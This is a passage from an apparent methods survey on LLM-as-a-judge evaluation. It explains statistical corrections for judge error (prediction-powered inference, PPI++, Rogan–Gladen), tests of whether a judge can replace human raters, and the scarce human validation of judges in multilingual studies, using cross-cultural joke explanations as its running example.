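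Prediction-powered inference is more precise but depends on a different assumption, that the labelled sample represents the explanations being scored. Suppose the researchers labelled explanations of easier jokes from culture B, and people passed 60% of them while the judge passed 73%. The basic method would apply this difference of −13 points and estimate 49% instead of 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 40%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on easy and hard jokes. With human labels only from culture A, both methods would give about 61% for culture B.

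PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's comparison, but it was not always right. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. For a judge this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, constrained maximum likelihood, and notes that existing corrections usually estimate the judge's error rates before adjusting the score.

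Prediction-powered inference would have suited the captioning study. Xu and colleagues had people score a fixed 20% of the test items and a judge score the other 80%, then averaged the results directly. If the judge's scores were one point too high on average, the final average was 0.8 points too high. If the judge had also scored the human-rated 20%, they could have measured its error there and used it to correct the other 80%.

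### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Correction methods estimate an average, but researchers may also want to know whether they can use a judge in place of another human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. Suppose three people rate an explanation as pass, pass and fail, and the judge rates it as pass. With the third person left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins that item. A tie counts for both sides. The judge beats a rater if, across all the items, its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The researchers set this margin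 to reflect how much more a person costs than the judge. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for making several comparisons.

Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for its price, though it may still be slightly worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues found at least one passing model for nine of ten datasets, but they tried six models and four prompting methods, so there were many chances for a pass on each dataset.

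The test also assumes that the other raters, as a group, are a good standard. Suppose three raters come from culture A and two from culture B, and the judge always gives the same answer as the raters from A. When the test leaves out a rater from A, the judge ties with that rater. When it leaves out a rater from B, three of the four remaining raters come from A, so the judge wins wherever the cultures disagree. The judge would match or beat all five raters even though its answers never reflect culture B where the two differ. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

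In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) warn about the same problem and recommend running the test separately within each group. Their version doesn't require the same people to rate every item, so it is more practical for a study that recruits different raters for each culture. It repeatedly draws at least three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, a judge passes if the test shows that the substitution raises disagreement by less than 10%. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below that there is little human agreement for the judge to preserve.

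HumorRank's figures allow a rough version of this check. Human disagreement was 1 − 0.416, or 0.584, so a judge could lower alpha by up to 0.058, to about 0.358. Alpha was 0.446 when the Llama judge replaced the first rater and 0.421 when Qwen did. Both are above the limit, but the full test replaces a random rater on each item and allows for sampling error.

Omar and colleagues found that judges passed this test in only 71 of 201 combinations of 18 judges and 20 datasets. Using the best of several prompts for each judge raised the number to 95, though some of the extra passes may be due to luck in choosing the prompt. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 as well.

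### When to send explanations to people

Disagreement between judges is a useful signal that a person should review an explanation, as it was in the riddle study. A researcher might also send people any comparison in which the judge changes its verdict when the explanations swap places, and every explanation from a culture for which nobody has tested the judge.

Judges often make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong score. People should therefore also check a random sample of the explanations on which the judges agree.

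Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measure this tendency by estimating a question's difficulty from how many other models get it wrong, then calculating how often two models should fail together if only difficulty linked their failures. Extra shared failures suggest a shared blind spot, especially on easy questions. The approach is similar to an idea in item response theory, a set of statistical methods from exam design that separate a question's difficulty from the test-taker's ability.

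Across 18 models, this measure correlated at 0.508 with judges' tendency to endorse wrong answers. Giving less weight to judges that shared failures with the evaluated model or with other judges raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over majority voting. The method needs questions with known answers, so a team studying jokes would first need a set of explanations with reliable human labels.

When researchers send people the explanations that the judges disagreed on, those explanations will usually make each judge look worse than it is, because they are not a random sample. Researchers should calculate error rates from a separate random sample or adjust for how they selected the explanations.

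### Current practice

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its scores are raw or corrected, whether the evaluated models share one set of error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each evaluated model, with intervals. A study of jokes from several cultures should give the same figures for each culture.

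Few researchers who use judges across languages have the data to do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* surveyed 33 papers, and according to its appendix, only 15 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in every language they covered. Two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight did not check the judge at all. Three of those eight used judges on languages with relatively little digital text, including Nepali and Yorùbá. The survey covers one archive of language-processing research up to November 2025, and practice may have improved since.

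The papers that did check such languages suggest the omission matters. Watts and colleagues studied ten Indian languages and found that kappa between human raters and GPT-4 averaged 0.49 for comparing two answers and 0.31 for scoring answers one at a time. Agreement on the individual scores was particularly low for Bengali and Odia.

In another of the surveyed papers, Boughorbel and Hawasly translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic and had GPT-4 judge the answers, citing GPT-4's 85% agreement with people in English. This is much like using culture A's error rates for culture B. Without any human labels in Arabic, nobody can tell how wrong the scores might be.
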